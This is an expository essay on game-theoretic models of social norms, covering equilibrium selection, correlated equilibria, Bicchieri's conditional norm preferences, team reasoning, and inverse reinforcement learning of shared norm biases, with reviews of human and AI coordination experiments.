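Some theorists, including the economist Ken Binmore, believe that a norm only needs to select an equilibrium. *The Social Contract, The Game of Life* (Skyrms, 2022) examines Binmore's treatment of morality as a device for selecting an equilibrium in the "Game of Life", the long-running interaction between members of a society.

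The case for this view starts with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where steady cooperation can be an equilibrium and always defecting is one too. A norm of cooperation can select the cooperative equilibrium, and each person then has a selfish reason to comply, even if compliance itself brings no reward. The theory also explains why societies whose members have similar preferences can have different norms, since they may have settled on different equilibria.

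One explanation for why people cooperate with strangers they will never meet again is that they learned their habits in repeated interactions and carry them into unfamiliar situations. On this account, someone who cooperates in a single laboratory round is not necessarily pursuing an unusual kind of reward, and may not be calculating at all. If cooperation is a misplaced habit, it should fade as people learn from experience that each round really is a one-off, whereas people who have a norm bias with d above 2 should continue to cooperate.

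A large enough added term can make almost any behaviour optimal, while a theory of equilibrium selection can only explain behaviour that is already an equilibrium of the underlying game. Krupka and Weber partly address this problem by measuring the norm separately from the behaviour it is meant to explain.

The dictator game is harder for the selection view to explain. For someone who cares only about money, keeping everything is the single best choice, so there is no second equilibrium for a norm to select. Habit might still explain why people share and why their choices depend on how researchers present the game. But Krupka and Weber's participants traded money for appropriate behavior at a fairly stable rate, as one would expect if people weigh a norm against money.

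The simple argument also requires the repetition to be open-ended. If both players know which round is the last, neither has any later cooperation to lose in that round, so both defect. Then nothing they do in the second-to-last round can affect the last, so they defect there too, and so on back to the first. Skyrms finds three viable ways to treat games with a finite horizon, and they have different consequences for Binmore's account of morality.

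In *Social Norms: Repeated Interactions, Punishment, and Context Dependence*, Grose and Paternotte argue that Binmore and Bicchieri disagree most deeply over the choice between one-shot and repeated games. They also argue that we cannot combine the two accounts simply by giving each its own kind of game.

In *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, Bicchieri and Sontuoso agree with Binmore that norms differ from social preferences, which they describe as stable dispositions towards a fixed principle. They think norms are solutions that particular groups find to particular problems. But they still explain compliance by people's preferences, which they say depend on what people expect of one another.

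In *Norms as Equilibria*, the philosopher Bernd Lahno (2016) raises the more basic objection that traditional rational choice theory cannot fully explain why norms motivate people. An equilibrium gives people a reason to comply when complying benefits them, but it does not explain why they feel that they ought to.

### Signals that give each agent a part

A norm can also coordinate people by telling them how to respond to a public signal. Consider two drivers who approach a crossroads from different streets. Puelma Touzel uses a game of chicken to model this situation, and with one choice of numbers the rewards are:

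| | Other stops | Other goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Stops** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Goes** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If nothing distinguishes the drivers, the only equilibrium in which both behave the same way is for each to go half the time. Each then gets 2 on average, and they crash in a quarter of encounters.

A traffic light now shows green to one driver and red to the other, with each equally likely to get green. A driver who sees green knows the other will stop, so going is worth 4 and stopping is worth 3. A driver who sees red knows the other will go, so stopping is worth 1 and going is worth 0. Both have a reason to obey, and their average reward rises to 2.5.

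This is a *correlated equilibrium*. A device draws a combination of recommended actions, one for each agent, from a known probability distribution, and each agent sees only its own. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no agent expects to gain by doing something else, given what its own recommendation reveals about the others'. Write p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) for the probability that agent i receives the recommendation aᵢ and the others receive a₋ᵢ. Then for every recommendation aᵢ and every alternative aᵢ′,

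Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)[Rᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − Rᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0

where the sum runs over the others' possible recommendations a₋ᵢ. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the agents' actions are independent of one another.

The average reward can rise further if the light sometimes shows red to both drivers. If it does so a third of the time, a driver who sees red knows that the other is equally likely to have red or green. Stopping and going then both give an expected reward of 2, so the driver still has no reason to disobey, and the average reward rises to about 2.67. With any more double reds, a driver who sees red would do better to go. Puelma Touzel calculates how this limit on double reds falls as the temptation to go when the other driver stops increases.

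Gintis proposes that social norms work like the traffic light. He calls a norm a *choreographer* because it gives each person a part that is worth playing as long as the others play theirs. One of his examples is a rule of property for two people who want the same piece of land, worth 2. If both fight, each gets −1 on average because of injuries. If one backs down, the other gets the land, and if both back down, each gets 1. When neither can tell who has the better claim, each fights half the time in equilibrium and gets only 0.5 on average. Under the rule "whoever arrived first fights, and the latecomer backs down", they never fight, each gets 1 on average, and neither can gain by breaking the rule alone.

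A rule based on who arrived first settles who should give way in chicken. Both players follow the same rule, but it assigns them different actions. A norm bias could include this rule by using "arrived first" as a feature, but players who expect each other to follow the rule need no extra reward for doing so.

Gintis bases his view on a theorem Robert Aumann published in 1987. Roughly, if players are rational and start from the same beliefs about the possible situations, their choices form a correlated equilibrium. Gintis supposes that a shared culture provides these common beliefs. He accepts that the theory does not apply where people disagree fundamentally about how their society works.

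Signals cannot help in the one-round prisoner's dilemma, because defection earns more whatever the other player does, so a player told to cooperate does better by ignoring the advice. But a signal can help when combined with a norm bias. With d = 1.5 and no signal, either one player always cooperates while the other always defects, or each cooperates half the time and they sometimes both defect. With a signal, they can follow a correlated equilibrium in which they both cooperate in a third of encounters and only one cooperates in the rest.

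Gintis himself needs something like a norm bias when people have private temptations. Suppose a police officer earns a reward worth 10 for reporting a crime accurately, and the offender offers a bribe worth 14 to be let go. No public signal can depend on a bribe that only the officer knows about, so a self-interested officer takes it. Gintis therefore gives officers a *normative predisposition*, a willingness to forgo up to a certain amount to do their part, which is equivalent to an own-conduct norm bias. In this example, an officer willing to forgo more than 4 refuses the bribe.

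Even a slight predisposition to follow a norm is sometimes enough to sustain it. Gintis describes a chain of strangers in which each person can help the next, knowing only whether that person helped someone in the previous round. In an example where helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 4, there is an equilibrium in which people always help those who helped, and help those who didn't with probability 3/4. But each person is indifferent between helping and refusing, so they have no self-interested reason to follow this pattern. A signal that prescribes each person's action can sustain the pattern if people slightly prefer to comply.

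Equilibrium selection and public signals therefore explain how norms can last among self-interested people and how one rule can assign people different roles, but not why anyone would turn down a secret bribe. A norm bias can explain the refusal, but not why a group has that particular bias or why the bias is as strong as it is.

### A pedestrian and a vehicle

The crossing game in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* also requires one player to give way. The pedestrian and the vehicle each start with 50 points and lose some whenever they change speed. Whoever crosses first gets another 50. In a collision, the vehicle's score becomes −100 and the pedestrian's −150. Most of the paper tests language models, but a supplementary experiment compares two reinforcement learners, one with added norm terms and one without.

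The two learners had the same network, training method and selection of partners, and each trained for 256,000 decisions. The first learner's reward depended on its own score, its progress and the risk of a collision. The second learner's reward had the same terms, plus penalties for leaving the outcome uncertain for too long and for having both players push ahead or both hold back. It also included a reward for any increase in the two players' expected combined score.

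Each player's angle measures how much that player pushes or yields, from 0° for complete selfishness to 90° for complete altruism. When the two players' angles add up to about 90°, one is claiming priority while the other yields.

| | Without norm terms | With norm terms |
|---|---|---|
| **Estimated collision probability** | About 0.15 | About 0.05 |
| **Sum of the two angles** | 75° | About 90° |
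| **Weight on collision risk in the reward** | 0.015 | 0.030 |
| **Weight on progress in the reward** | 0.035 | 0.025 |

The last two rows make the results difficult to interpret. The researchers tuned each reward function separately, and the learner with norm terms ended up with twice the penalty for collision risk and less reward for moving forward. Either change could reduce collisions without any norm. The improvement in the angles is also unsurprising, since the learner with norm terms got a penalty whenever the sum of the angles moved away from 90°.

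A tournament among ten policies gives better evidence. Each pair played 1,000 games in each arrangement of roles. The learner with norm terms had the highest average individual score and the highest combined score with its partners. The learner without them also did fairly well individually, but its combined score was notably lower, so much of its success came at its partners' expense.

Only the learner had the added terms, so the experiment does not test a shared norm bias. Its training partners were fixed policies copied from human players and language models, and they did not learn from rewards during the experiment. The results suggest that norm terms can help one agent deal with various partners, but not that agents do better when they all have the same terms.

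The reward for combined score depends on the change from one step to the next, like a potential-based bonus. But a potential-based bonus also has to cancel by the end of the game, and the published formula doesn't include a step that does this, so the learner keeps a small reward for finishing with a high combined score. The other two norm terms penalise the current situation, so they can change which policy is best.

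A separate test with language models comes closer to the question of shared norms. The researchers prompted a model with different combinations of three principles, trained small policies to imitate its decisions, and had each policy play a copy of itself. Policies without the principle of advantage awareness, which favours the player whose role or starting position gives it an edge, consistently scored lower. Two identical players need some difference between them to decide who goes first, and this principle lets them use their roles and starting positions.

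## Why agents who share the bias must expect others to comply

The norm biases described so far apply to an agent's own conduct, whatever the others do. Ho and colleagues also assume that every agent knows the others will follow the norm, and it isn't obvious why they need this assumption. A driver who loses reward for every minute she drives on the left has a reason to keep right even if she doesn't know what other drivers will do.

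"Must expect" could mean several things. Expecting compliance might be part of what it means to follow a social norm. Complying might not benefit an agent unless others comply too. Agents who know that they all have the same bias might work out that the others will comply. Or the expectation might just be a feature of joint planning, which lets Ho and colleagues' agents act as if the others will do their parts without having to predict what they will do.

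These claims need separate arguments. For example, a definition can't make it safe to keep right, and a planner that assumes cooperation can be wrong.

### Expectations in the definition

Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), makes expectations part of the definition. A rule for some kind of mixed-motive situation is a social norm in a population if enough people know that the rule exists and applies there, and would prefer to follow it under two conditions:

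- They believe that enough others follow it. Bicchieri calls this an empirical expectation, and it is the same thing as an expectation of compliance.
- They believe that enough others expect them to follow it. This is a *normative expectation*, which usually means a belief that others think one ought to comply. Some people also need to believe that others may sanction them.

"Enough" can be a different number for each person. The norm exists if enough people have this conditional preference, but the population follows it only if enough of them also believe that the conditions hold.

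On this definition, someone who would follow a rule regardless of what she expected others to do is not following a social norm. Bicchieri would call her rule a personal or moral norm. The claim that norm followers must expect others to comply is therefore true by definition, but it doesn't explain why anyone would stop complying when others stop.

Bicchieri also gives a more substantial reason in the book's first chapter, *The Rules We Live By*, which describes a man who has heard so many lies that he expects more, but who believes that other people expect him to tell the truth. Bicchieri thinks he would probably consider their expectation illegitimate and feel no guilt about lying. If so, a normative expectation has little force without an expectation of compliance. An expectation of compliance also has little force without a normative expectation, since a person who expects everyone else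 to cut the cake fairly may still take a bigger slice when nobody is looking.

### How sure an agent has to be

The strategic argument relies on two assumptions rather than a definition. It assumes that the norm bias has a limited size, and that complying brings more private reward when others comply than when they don't. If the bias is too small to make complying worthwhile when nobody else does, but big enough when everybody does, there must be some probability of others complying at which the agent is indifferent, and complying is worthwhile only above it.

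Suppose both drivers in the driving game get a bonus of 0.5 for keeping right, and let p be the probability that the other driver keeps right. The expected rewards are:

Keeping right: 1.5p − 9.5(1 − p) = 11p − 9.5

Keeping left: −10p + 1(1 − p) = 1 − 11p

Keeping right has the higher expected reward if p, the probability that the other driver keeps right, is above 10.5/22, or about 0.477. A driver who puts p at 0.4 expects a reward of −5.1 from keeping right and −3.4 from keeping left. She therefore keeps left, even though she has the norm bias and both drivers would get the most reward if both kept right.

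The same calculation works for any game with two players and two actions. Let A be the private reward an agent gains by complying instead of violating when the other player complies, and let B be the gain when the other player violates. Either can be negative. With an unconditional norm bias worth b, complying pays if

pA + (1 − p)B + b > 0

In the driving game, A is 11 and B is −11, so the threshold is (11 − b)/22. It is one half without a norm, falls as the bonus b grows, and reaches zero when b is 11.

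In the prisoner's dilemma, A is −2 and B is −1, so complying is worth less when the other player complies, which violates the argument's second assumption. If defecting carries a penalty d whatever the other player does, the condition for complying becomes p < d − 1. Expectations then matter only when d is between 1 and 2, which makes the game chicken. In that game, a player who expects the other to comply is less willing to comply.

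So an unconditional norm bias supports the claim in the driving game but not in the prisoner's dilemma, which is the kind of game Bicchieri's definition is about.

### A cost that depends on the other player

The prisoner's dilemma changes if players feel a penalty for defecting only when the other player cooperates. This penalty is a *conditional norm bias*, which applies only if others comply.

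| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 − d |
| **Defects** | 5 − d, 0 | 1, 1 |

If d is above 2, a player who expects the other to cooperate does best by cooperating, but a player who expects defection still does best by defecting, because a payoff of 1 is better than 0. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both equilibria. The game has become a coordination game, and Bicchieri says norms transform games in this way.

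Cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth p(5 − d) + (1 − p), so cooperating pays when

p > 1/(d − 1)

No finite d reduces this threshold to zero, so agents with this kind of bias need to expect compliance. Even a player who would hate to exploit a cooperator has no reason to cooperate with someone who is certain to defect.

The economist Raúl López-Pérez proposed a similar model in 2008. In it, a player who has internalised a norm loses utility by breaking it, and loses more when more of the other players respect it.

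Bicchieri's own utility function has a similar effect, but it adds a cost for victims. Player i's utility is

Uᵢ = πᵢ − kᵢL

where πᵢ is the player's material payoff and L is the most that any player loses because someone else broke the norm. The constant kᵢ measures how sensitive player i is to the norm, and someone with kᵢ = 0 cares only about the material payoff. The norm of cooperation applies only to a player whose partner cooperates, so L is zero when both defect.

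In this prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator whose partner defects gets 0 instead of 3, so L is 3. The defector's utility falls from 5 to 5 − 3k. But the victim's also falls, from 0 to −3k, because in Bicchieri's account someone who is sensitive to a norm dislikes being the victim of a violation as well as committing one. With this function, cooperating pays when

p > (3k + 1)/(6k − 1)

The extra loss for victims greatly affects how sure a player has to be that others will comply. In the table, the norm lowers the payoff of a player who exploits a cooperator by the same amount in both versions.

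| Cost of exploiting a cooperator | Threshold if only the defector pays it | Threshold if the victim loses as much |
|---|---|---|
| **2.5** | 0.667 | 0.875 |
| **3** | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| **5** | 0.25 | 0.667 |
| **11** | 0.1 | 0.571 |

In Bicchieri's version, a player who cares more about the norm is more willing to cooperate with cooperators but also more afraid of meeting a defector. As k, the weight the player puts on the norm, grows, the probability of cooperation the player must expect from the other falls towards one half but never reaches it.

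This reveals an error in Bicchieri's worked example. Players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Bicchieri sets k to 2 and concludes that a norm follower will cooperate if the other player is more than 50% likely to be one too. With those numbers, the threshold is 5/7, or about 71%. It approaches 50% only as k becomes very large.

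Some people see only a prisoner's dilemma, while norm followers have preferences that turn it into a coordination game. A norm follower therefore always has to estimate the chance that the other player is also a norm follower, and revises that estimate when someone defects. This fits a common pattern in experiments where people play such games repeatedly, in which cooperation starts high and then drops steeply once some players defect.

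In *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms*, Bicchieri and Sontuoso (2020) describe a later version, which they first published in 2015, that builds the expectation into the utility function. The norm term is multiplied by 1 if the player believes that every other player will follow some rule, and by 0 otherwise. When the multiplier is 1, the player loses more utility the further others' payoffs fall short of what those others initially expected. A player therefore needs beliefs about both what others will do and what payoffs they initially expected.

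Ho and colleagues' formula could express a conditional cost if one feature recorded that an agent defected while its partner cooperated. But beliefs are not normally part of the state, so the formula couldn't include the 2015 switch without a richer description of the agents.

### Knowing that the others share the bias

One suggestion is that an agent that needs to expect compliance can base that expectation on the shared bias. For example, a driver who knows that the other driver also prefers keeping right may think she can predict what he will do.

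But what he does depends on what he expects her to do, and that depends on what he thinks she expects him to do. If he thinks she will keep left, he will keep left too, despite his bias. Even if she knows his reward function, she can't tell where this chain of guesses ends. *The Rules We Live By* makes the same point about coordination games in general. Common knowledge of the game and of the players' rationality is usually not enough to pick out one equilibrium.

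The players could start by treating each of the other's actions as equally likely. In the driving game with a bonus of 0.5, a probability of one half is above the threshold of 0.477, so each driver's best response is to keep right. Each can then work out that the other will do the same, so a small shared bias is enough to raise p to 1.

With a conditional cost in the prisoner's dilemma, the result depends on whether d is above or below 3. If d is 5, the threshold is 0.25 and the same reasoning leads both players to cooperate. If d is 2.5, the threshold is 0.667, so both players' first response is to defect. Each then predicts that the other will defect, so both keep defecting, even though each knows that the other would rather cooperate with a cooperator. With Bicchieri's utility function, the threshold is always above one half in this game, so players who start from an even guess defect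 however much they care about the norm.

The even guess is also arbitrary. A driver who has just arrived from a country where people keep left may start at 0.4, in which case a bonus of 0.5 isn't enough. Bicchieri suggests that norm followers may start higher because people tend to assume that others are like themselves. That would help them cooperate, but they can't deduce the higher guess from the shared bias.

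Agents need no starting guess to deduce that others will comply if the bias is large enough to make complying the best choice whatever anyone expects. In the driving game, this means a bonus above 11. But then agents with the bias would comply even without expecting others to.

Expectations of compliance more commonly come from experience. Bicchieri says that people expect others to follow a norm because they have seen them follow it over a long time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes norms, on this view, as clusters of self-fulfilling expectations. People comply because they expect others to comply, and their behaviour then confirms the expectation. In the same way, people who have seen others defect can come to expect defection and defect themselves, so two groups with the same norm bias can behave differently because they have different pasts.

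### Reasoning as a team

The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach thought the problem lay in the question each player asks. They illustrated this with a game called Hi-Lo. Suppose two friends who can't contact each other must each go to one of two cafés. Each gets 10 if they both go to the good one, 1 if they both go to the bad one, and nothing if they miss each other.

Each friend's best response is to go to whichever café the other will go to. Both going to the bad café is therefore an equilibrium, and best-response reasoning doesn't rule it out, even though the good café seems like the obvious choice. If each friend starts by assuming the other is equally likely to go to either café, both will choose the good one, but it seems odd that they should need to imagine each other tossing a coin.

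In *team reasoning*, each player asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what I expect you to do?" The two friends do best if both go to the good café, so each goes there without first having to predict what the other will do. If each knows that the other reasons this way, each can then expect the other to go there too.

The driving game with a small bonus is a Hi-Lo game, since both drivers get 1.5 if they both keep right and 1 if they both keep left. Ho and colleagues cite Bacharach for the idea, and their joint planner is a team reasoner. It would also choose mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma with a conditional penalty of 2.5, because the two players together get 6 if both cooperate, 2.5 if only one does and 2 if neither does. Players who start from an even guess end up defecting in that game.

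One objection to team reasoning is that it assumes what it was supposed to show, because asking what "we" should do makes sense only if there is a "we" that will act on the answer. A driver who keeps right as her part of the best plan may crash if the other driver never thought of it as a joint plan. Sugden accepted that people need some assurance that others are also reasoning as a team. Bacharach thought that people start to think as a team when they see that they share an interest, but he allowed that some might not.

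That chance brings the expectation of compliance back. Suppose each driver is a team reasoner with probability ω (omega), and otherwise keeps left out of habit. A team reasoner can compare two plans for whoever is on the team. If they keep left, the two drivers always get a total of 2. If they keep right, the expected total is

3ω² − 39ω(1 − ω) + 2(1 − ω)²

Keeping right is the better plan only if ω is above 43/44, or about 0.977. The drivers' shared preference for the right is so small compared with the harm of a crash that a careful team reasoner needs to be almost certain that the other driver will comply.

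In the prisoner's dilemma with a conditional cost of 2.5, by contrast, cooperating raises the players' expected total reward for any ω above zero if those who aren't team reasoners defect. But when ω is 0.4, a team reasoner can expect only 1.2 for herself if she cooperates, compared with 1.6 if she defects. Team reasoning gets her to cooperate below the threshold because she stops maximising her own reward, not because she has found a reason to expect others to comply.

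Ho and colleagues' narrow-grid experiment gives some evidence that people do more than respond to each other's past moves. Suppose one player has just passed along the centre row and the other along the top. If each expects the other to repeat this, the first player can use the centre or the bottom equally well, and the second can use the top or the bottom. If both choose at random, they keep the same arrangement a quarter of the time and collide in the bottom row another quarter of the time. Human players changed rows in only 14% of rounds, about as often as the joint planners did and much less often than the best-response model did.

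However, this doesn't show that people reason as teams, because the best-response model in the experiment had no norm bias. A slight preference for the established arrangement would have removed that model's ties too.

### Norms that describe what others will do

Another approach includes the expectation in the norm itself. Building on a 2019 theory by Bryce Morsky and Erol Akçay, Puelma Touzel represents a norm as a pair of policies, a *prescription* for what the agent should do and a *description* of what the other player will do. The description determines whether the agent has good reason to adopt the norm, but it doesn't change the agent's reward.

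A norm is *rational* in this theory if an agent who expects others to behave as it describes couldn't earn more by following a different policy. "Keep right, and others keep right" is rational in the driving game, but "Cooperate, and others cooperate" is not rational in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, because an agent who expects others to cooperate can get 5 by defecting. It becomes rational with a conditional cost of 2.5, which reduces the value of defecting to 2.5, less than the 3 from cooperating. Agents ignore norms that aren't rational and use a default strategy instead.

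An agent can also have an expectation that makes compliance rational but can't be true of everyone. When two drivers play chicken at the crossroads, the norm "go, and the other driver stops" is rational, because going is worth 4 against a driver who stops and stopping is worth only 3. But if both drivers adopt it, they crash. Morsky and Akçay call a norm *consistent* if its prescription is still rational when the other player follows the same norm, so this norm is not consistent. The norm "go on green and stop on red, and the other driver does the same" is consistent whenever obeying the light is a correlated equilibrium.

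Morsky and Akçay prove that a norm must be consistent to be evolutionarily stable. A norm is evolutionarily stable, roughly, if a population that has adopted it can resist a few agents with a different norm. Correct expectations can therefore arise without anybody deducing them, because agents whose norms lead them to crash do badly and others stop copying them.

This is probably the neatest way to capture Ho and colleagues' verbal definition, in which people follow a norm and expect others to follow it too. But a description of this kind specifies exactly what the other driver will do in response to each signal. It can't represent a driver who thinks there is a 40% chance that the other will keep right, and the thresholds need probabilities like that one.

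### People who comply regardless

In theory, agents don't need to expect others to comply if their norm bias is unconditional and large enough to outweigh anything the others might do. Moral norms, as Bicchieri describes them, seem to work like this.

In a footnote, though, she concedes that moral norms may be conditional too. In a community where murder is a daily event, someone might at first resist violence, then react to it and finally take part. She cites the recollections of concentration camp survivors and SS officers as evidence of how fragile people's principles can be. One explanation, based on the strategic argument, is that an unconditional norm bias can be very large and still be finite. A person loses more by refusing to use violence when everyone else uses it, so a bias that is large enough in a peaceful town might be too small in such a community.

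We can test whether people's norm biases are conditional by studying a situation where other people's behaviour doesn't affect anyone's private reward. Someone who still complies only when others do must have a conditional bias, because a person with an unconditional bias should ignore what others do in that situation.

Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, used a task like this in a series of online experiments with 14,034 participants. Each participant moved a circle across a screen, past a red traffic light, to a finishing line. They started with 20 units of money and lost one every second. Participants read that the rule was to wait until the light turned green, but also that they would earn the most by going as fast as possible. Breaking the rule harmed nobody and brought no punishment.

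Waiting cost participants about half of what they could have earned, but 70% of 4,970 people waited. Of another 2,762 people, who first had to answer questions about how the rule would affect their earnings, 58% waited. In a version without a traffic light, where the rule was to wait in a grey area until a cross disappeared, 60% complied.

To separate conditional from unconditional compliance, Gächter and colleagues asked 159 people what they would do in each of five cases, ranging from 0–20% of others following the rule to 81–100%. They asked another 158 people what they would do depending on how many others disapproved of breaking the rule.

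| | Depending on how many others comply | Depending on how many others disapprove |
|---|---|---|
| **Always complied** | 20% | 19% |
| **Never complied** | 34% | 29% |
| **Complied above some level** | 31% | 30% |
| **Followed no steady pattern** | 15% | 22% |
| **Average compliance in the lowest case** | 28.5% | 35.2% |
| **Average compliance in the highest case** | 56% | 56% |

About a fifth of these people complied regardless of what they expected others to do, so Ho and colleagues' unconditional term is enough to describe them. Nearly a third behaved as if they had a conditional norm bias, and about as many would not wait in any of the five cases. A model that gives everyone the same bias, conditional or unconditional, doesn't fit this mixture.

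The mixture also makes expectations matter less than in the two-player games, where a small change in p can move both players from one equilibrium to the other. Average compliance rises by only about a third of a percentage point for each extra percentage point of others who comply. If it rises in a straight line between the lowest and highest cases, expected and actual compliance match only at around 40%. A group like this wouldn't settle on everyone or no one complying.

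In another experiment, people did the task while watching circles that replayed the movements of earlier participants. With no peers on the screen, 77% complied, compared with 55% when six peers all broke the rule. A single rule-breaker in a group of two or more lowered compliance by around eight percentage points, but peers who all followed the rule didn't raise it significantly, possibly because people already expected most others to comply. When a separate group guessed the compliance rate in the basic task, the median guess was 60%, close to the true figure. Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues (2025), in *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule‐Following*, also found that seeing violations leads to more violations.

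These experiments are limited as evidence about social norms because the researchers stated the rule outright. Some of the people who always waited may have just been following instructions. An informal norm, which nobody announces, might have fewer unconditional followers.

Bicchieri and Erte Xiao tested a more familiar kind of norm in 2009, using the dictator game. Before dividing the money, participants learned what earlier participants had done, what they had said people ought to do, or both. When the two conflicted, participants tended to follow what others had done. Other people's generosity didn't affect how much a participant could keep, so the strategic argument can't explain this. The result suggests that many people's preference for sharing is itself conditional, and depends more on what they expect others to do than on what they think others approve of.

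## How a shared bias is inferred from behaviour

In those dictator games, the researchers told participants what other people had done. A newcomer to a town has to watch people queue, keep right or walk around a lawn, and work out which norm, if any, they are following. If norms are part of people's reward functions, she has to infer what people want from what they do.

### From actions to rewards

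*Inverse reinforcement learning* is reasoning of this kind. It starts with observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a policy that earns as much reward as possible. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a woman who walks past a Korean and a Lebanese food truck to reach a Mexican one. An observer can infer that she knew the Mexican truck was there and that she prefers it to the others.

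Behaviour is always consistent with more than one reward function. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, an early paper on the problem, characterises the whole set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. That set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal when no action earns any reward. Behaviour also can't reveal potential-based bonuses, since adding one doesn't change which policy is optimal.

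A learner therefore needs some way to rank the candidates. A Bayesian learner gives each one a prior probability, then favours those that made the observed actions likely. This requires an assumption about how people choose. A standard one is that they usually take the better action but sometimes make mistakes:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(βQ(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward a person can expect after taking action a in state s, and β measures how reliably people pick the better action.

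Suppose a man is driving alone on a road where both sides give him the same private reward. If β is 1 and a norm bias makes keeping right worth 2.2 more than keeping left, he keeps right with probability 0.9. Without the norm bias, the probability is 0.5.

Now suppose the newcomer thinks there is a 0.1 chance that the town has a keep-right norm. She then sees five cars, each alone on the road and each on the right. Bayes' rule gives her new belief:

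0.1 × 0.9⁵ / (0.1 × 0.9⁵ + 0.9 × 0.5⁵) ≈ 0.68

Each car on the right multiplies the odds of a norm by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. A car on the left multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, which cancels the evidence from nearly three cars on the right. If the sixth car keeps left, her belief falls to about 0.30.

### Learning about one person from another

If the whole town has the same norm bias, it doesn't matter to the calculation whether the newcomer saw one driver five times or five drivers once each. But if each driver independently has a 0.1 chance of having the bias, five sightings of five different drivers support much weaker conclusions.

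| | One norm bias for everyone | A separate bias for each driver |
|---|---|---|
| **Belief that a driver she has seen has the bias** | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| **Belief that a driver she hasn't seen has the bias** | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| **Probability that an unfamiliar driver keeps right** | 0.77 | 0.54 |

In the right-hand column, she learns nothing about a sixth driver from watching the first five. She can pool observations of different people only if she assumes that they share the norm, or at least that people in the same town tend to be alike. That assumption lets her expect others to comply based on how some people have behaved.

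The difference can change what the newcomer does. In the prisoner's dilemma with a conditional cost of 2.5, a player cooperates only if she is more than 66.7% sure that the other player will. If the same numbers described cooperation instead of driving, the newcomer would cooperate with a stranger under the first assumption and defect under the second.

Pooling observations of different drivers also has risks. One eccentric who drives on the left lowers an observer's confidence that the rest of the town drives on the right. And if she sees five cars in a convoy, with four drivers copying the one in front, she has little more evidence than one car would give her.

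Ho and colleagues build the assumption of a shared norm into what they call group inverse reinforcement learning. Each agent looks for the norm bias that is most probable given the group's joint history ℋ, which records every state, every joint action and what happened next:

R_norm = argmax P(R_norm | ℋ)

The norm bias is a weighted sum of features, so an agent infers it by finding the most probable weights given past behaviour. The agent treats that behaviour as the work of one hypothetical agent that controls everybody, and works out what norm that agent would have. It then uses this norm in its own joint planning. In their simulations, Ho and colleagues allowed each weight to be only −1, 0 or 1, so six features give 3⁶ = 729 possible norm biases. Oldenburg and Tan's agents use a similar Bayesian update, but to learn written rules.

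Learners of this kind can create the norm that they infer. Suppose two players in the passing game start without a norm and by chance get past each other with one in the top row and the other in the centre. Norm biases that favour this arrangement now explain the history better than the alternatives. Because both players see the same events, use the same features and start with the same priors, they infer the same biases. Both therefore plan to repeat the arrangement, and each repetition strengthens the evidence for those biases.

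### Passing in a hallway

To test whether people learn like this, Ho and colleagues used the passing game, which they call the Hallway task. Two players start at opposite ends of the centre row, each standing on the other's goal. On every turn, both players move one square or wait. If they try to enter the same square or swap places, they collide and stay where they were. The round ends when either player reaches their goal, but the players earn a bonus only if both arrive at the same time.

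Each player is four squares from their goal, but the quickest joint solution takes six turns because at least one of them has to leave the centre row and come back. The other either waits two turns or detours on the opposite side.

Ho and colleagues recruited 50 people online and put them into 25 pairs, who played 20 rounds. Each person received $2, plus 10 cents for every successful round. The analysis left out one pair with missing data and another that didn't succeed in more than half of its rounds. The remaining 23 pairs succeeded in an average of 17.5 rounds, 15.2 of them in the minimum six turns.

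The researchers compared these pairs with two kinds of simulated pairs. Norm learners used group inverse reinforcement learning and joint planning. Best responders predicted each other's moves from past rounds, giving recent moves more weight, and then planned the best reply.

| | People compared with norm learners | People compared with best responders |
|---|---|---|
| **Successful rounds** | No significant difference | Significantly more |
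| **Rounds with a collision** | Significantly more | Significantly fewer |
| **How often players changed rows** | No significant difference | Significantly less often |
| **Variety in the pair's choice of rows (entropy)** | Higher, at 0.68 against 0.34 | Lower, at 0.68 against 1.34 |

The number of successes is weak evidence because the simulated agents learned only between rounds. Two best responders who collided could keep colliding until the round was lost, while people could change their behaviour during a round. The human figure for collisions lay between those of the two models and differed significantly from both, so it doesn't clearly support either. Ho and colleagues consider this result consistent with noisy or imperfect norm learning, but a mixture of norm learners and best responders might also produce it.

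Changes of row are the strongest evidence, since people's rate of 14% was close to the norm learners' and far below the best responders'.

But this result depends on how best responders choose between two equally good rows. Ho and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their model doesn't default to its previous choice, and that future studies would need to rule out this behaviour in people. If two best responders had passed in the top and centre rows and each broke ties by repeating their last choice, they would never change rows, even without a norm or a sense of acting as a team. The Hallway task is therefore evidence against best responders who break ties at random, but not against those who tend to repeat their last choice.

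### Carrying a norm to a new map

Ho and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether people apply what they have learned on one map to a new one. They recruited 45 more pairs and excluded three because of a technical error. Each pair played ten rounds on the Direct Courtyard map and then ten on the Indirect Courtyard map. Both maps have walls with entrances, and the players have to find a way past each other. Players can head straight for their goals through the entrances on the first map, but on the second they have to move up before they can cross.

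Changing the map helps show which features people use. On the first map, a player who passes above her goal's row is also above the entrances' row, so her behaviour fits either description. On the second map, the entrances are higher up, so the two descriptions can refer to different rows.

The researchers simulated 40 pairs of norm learners with each of three sets of features. Two sets were landmark-based: *goal-relative* features, as in the Hallway task, and *entrance-relative* features, which use the row of the entrances instead. The third set was agent-relative.

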